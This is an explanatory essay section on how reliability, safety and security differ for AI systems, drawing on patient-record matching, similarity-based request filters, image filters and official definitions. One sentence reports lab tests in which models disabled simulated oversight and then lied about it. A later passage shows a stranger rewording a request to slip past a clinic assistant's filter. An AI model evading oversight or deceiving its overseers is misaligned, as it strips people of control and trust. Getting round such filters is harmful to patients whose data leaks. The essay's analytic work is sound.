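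Even a score that weights violations by severity can hide the difference between rare serious violations and more frequent minor ones. An assistant that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). If the serious violation is sending a patient's HIV result to his employer, the clinic would much prefer the assistant that commits the minor violations. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and they exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

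A flip rate is also not evidence of intent, whether the user's or the model's. A misspelt name moves an embedding by the same amount whether a receptionist mistyped it or a patient misspelt it on purpose to hide an old prescription. Researchers need different tests to study whether a model works against the people in charge of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory tests in which models that had been told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

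### When a split file injures a patient

One objection is that unreliable judgments hurt people. A study in *BMJ Quality & Safety* compared 1,698 patients at 12 US hospitals who had duplicate records in the same computer system with 4,388 similar patients who had one record. According to AusDoc's *Duplicate medical records raise patients’ risk of dying in hospital by 400%*, 11% of the patients with duplicates died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others. The researchers suggest, in a summary from BMJ Group (2026), that staff may lose time searching several records or overlook key details.

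"Raise" in AusDoc's headline is too strong, because the study found only an association. Patients who arrive unconscious may be more likely to die and, because they are hard to identify, more likely to get a second record. Matching them with similar patients may not fully remove that difference. The published figures also don't show how many duplicates came from typos or from a model's similarity judgments. Still, the harm is plausible. AHRQ PSNet's *Matching identifiers in electronic health records* (2013), which summarises an earlier study of five academic medical centres, also describes duplicates as a risk factor for preventable errors.

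A reliability fault can injure someone, but the fault and the injury still need separate measurements. Suppose, using invented figures, that typos cause matching software to split 20 patient files per 1,000 registrations at both a clinic and an emergency department. At the clinic, receptionists ask every patient about allergies, so one split file in 20 leads to a medical mistake. In the emergency department, where some patients can't answer, five in 20 do. The software is equally unreliable in both places, but it contributes to five times as many mistakes in the emergency department.

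Leveson argues that harm arises in a whole system, so you can't establish that a component is safe by examining it alone. Her column gives the example of guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

Looking at the whole system also gives the hospital more ways to protect patients. Besides making the matching software more stable, it can show nurses a list of possible duplicates before they give any drugs. The hospital is also less likely to choose a harmful fix. For example, lowering the threshold until typos no longer split any files could wrongly merge two patients' files, and a doctor could then read the wrong patient's allergies. Leveson warns that a change that improves reliability can make a system less safe in this way.

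The split file is a reliability fault, but it can still be a serious problem. The emergency department might reasonably fix its matching software before fixing an assistant that occasionally reveals a patient's appointment time.

### When someone causes the flip on purpose

Another objection is that instability is a security matter because attackers exploit unstable judgments. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety, which is about unintended harm, from security, which is about deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes a letter, Bob's own calculation gives a different number. But someone who deliberately alters the message can also calculate a new checksum to match, unless the calculation uses a secret key that only Alice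 and Bob have.

Similarity tests have the same limitation. Random misspellings may almost never get a known fraudster's name past a shop's checks, while a worst-case search may quickly find one that does. So a low flip rate under random changes is useful evidence that accidental changes will rarely flip a judgment, but very weak evidence that an attacker can't flip one.

The model has the same weakness in both situations, but the situations differ in whether anyone is looking for it and what that person can gain. Some attacks do no harm, as when someone alters their own holiday photographs to stop an app from grouping them. Others don't require instability. An attacker can plant a false answer in a semantic cache because the cache is designed to match similar questions. A company could therefore remove every flip caused by a typo and still have a security problem.

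Security and safety are still closely linked. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), safety work deals with the consequences of failures, while security work protects particular parts of a system, and this protection is often a precondition for safety. Lin and colleagues add that safety problems can also affect security. For example, attackers can use a model's predictable biases to spread disinformation.

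### Filters that rely on similarity

The distinction is hardest to maintain when the similarity judgment itself is the safety measure. Suppose the clinic puts a filter in front of its assistant. The filter compares each request with stored examples of improper ones and blocks any request that scores 0.80 or more. "Send me Mr Okafor's blood test results" scores 0.84, so the filter blocks it. The stranger tries "What did Daniel Okafor's bloods show?", which scores 0.77, and the assistant sends the results. (The scores are invented.)

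The filter has a reliability fault because its decision flipped when only the wording of the request changed. The assistant behaved unsafely because it sent a patient's results without checking the recipient's identity. This was also a very simple attack, because the stranger reworded the request to get past the filter.

Retraining the filter on reworded requests would help, but the stranger could keep trying new wordings. A rule that keeps files locked until the requester proves their identity would prevent the disclosure whatever score the filter gave. Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of independent check. The clinic would find this remedy more easily if its incident report described the assistant's behaviour as well as the filter's flip.

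An image filter has no such backup. An explicit picture can upset a child no matter who uploaded it, so stability is close to a safety requirement. Leveson distinguishes a failure to meet requirements from a hazard, except when safety is the system's only goal. But most image filters are also meant to let harmless pictures through, so the exception doesn't strictly apply to them.

A filter's decisions can therefore flip in two directions, with very different consequences. Suppose small changes to 1,000 pictures flip 20 decisions. If 18 of the flips block harmless pictures and two let explicit ones through, the main effect is to annoy users. If the numbers are reversed, people are exposed to 18 explicit pictures, although the flip rate is still 2%. Operators need a separate rate for each direction. Both can matter in practice, since the attacks on explicit-image filters described earlier worked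 in both directions.

A filter whose decisions never change when a picture is slightly altered may still let every explicit drawing through if its stored examples are all photographs, so testers also need to check whether its decisions on unaltered pictures are correct.

### How official and research sources draw the lines

Official documents mostly separate accidents from attacks, but they disagree about what counts as reliability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency, defines these terms separately:

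- A reliable system can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions.
- A robust system maintains its level of performance in a variety of circumstances. NIST discusses robustness under the heading "valid and reliable".
- A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- A secure system protects confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use.
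- A resilient system can withstand unexpected events or changes, and security includes resilience.

NIST lists adversarial examples, inputs altered to cause a mistake, as a security concern. The categories in its framework have separate headings but overlap, because NIST also expects a robust system to minimise potential harm in unexpected settings. NIST is revising the framework.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it names adversarial examples. A flipped image match therefore falls under paragraph 4 if ordinary compression caused it and under paragraph 5 if a worst-case search did, so a tester can't tell which paragraph applies from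 the flip alone.

Bengio and colleagues use broader definitions. They describe reliability as how far a system works as its developer or user intends. Their examples of reliability problems include a model that misclassifies images when the lighting changes and an agent that sends a user's private image to an outside tool. Their glossary defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attack, and safety as being unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or misuse.

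Research agendas often place robustness under safety too. Lin and colleagues include robustness to natural changes in a model's inputs, and they report that some other researchers also include resistance to attacks. They trace the broad use of "safety" to early concerns about very powerful future systems. If such a system failed in unfamiliar conditions, the result could be catastrophic, so treating robustness as a separate subject made little sense. This reasoning is much less convincing when failures would do little harm, as in software that groups holiday photographs.

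The table applies each source's definitions to the examples in this section. Some of the entries are a matter of interpretation.

| Source | Typo splits a file | Assistant sends a file to a stranger | Altered image gets past a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | reliability and robustness | privacy, which NIST lists separately from safety | security |
| Article 15 | robustness | unclear, unless the stranger exploited a vulnerability | cybersecurity |
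| Bengio and colleagues | reliability | reliability | robustness |
| Lin and colleagues | safety | safety, or security if the stranger exploited a flaw | security |
| Pan and colleagues | reliability | reliability | reliability, if the stated conditions include attacks |

The widest disagreement is about the assistant. Pan and colleagues have a good argument. A deployed system includes permissions, stored data and human supervision as well as a model, and people depend on all of these. If the clinic requires its assistant to keep files private, an assistant that sends them to strangers is not performing as required, so it has also failed by NIST's definition of reliability.

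But this argument works only if the clinic wrote the requirement down. Leveson reports that virtually all the software-related accidents she has studied came from unsafe requirements, which the software met. If the clinic asked for an assistant that answers anyone who gives a patient's name, an assistant that gives Mr Okafor's results to a stranger is reliable even in the broad sense. A broad definition of reliability therefore covers more unsafe behaviour than a narrow one but can't replace a separate check for harm.

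Engineers, regulators and safety researchers can use the same word to mean different things, so a tester should describe what happened before labelling it. For example, all three would understand "a one-letter typing error split a patient's file, and a nurse missed an allergy recorded in the other half", even if they classified it differently.
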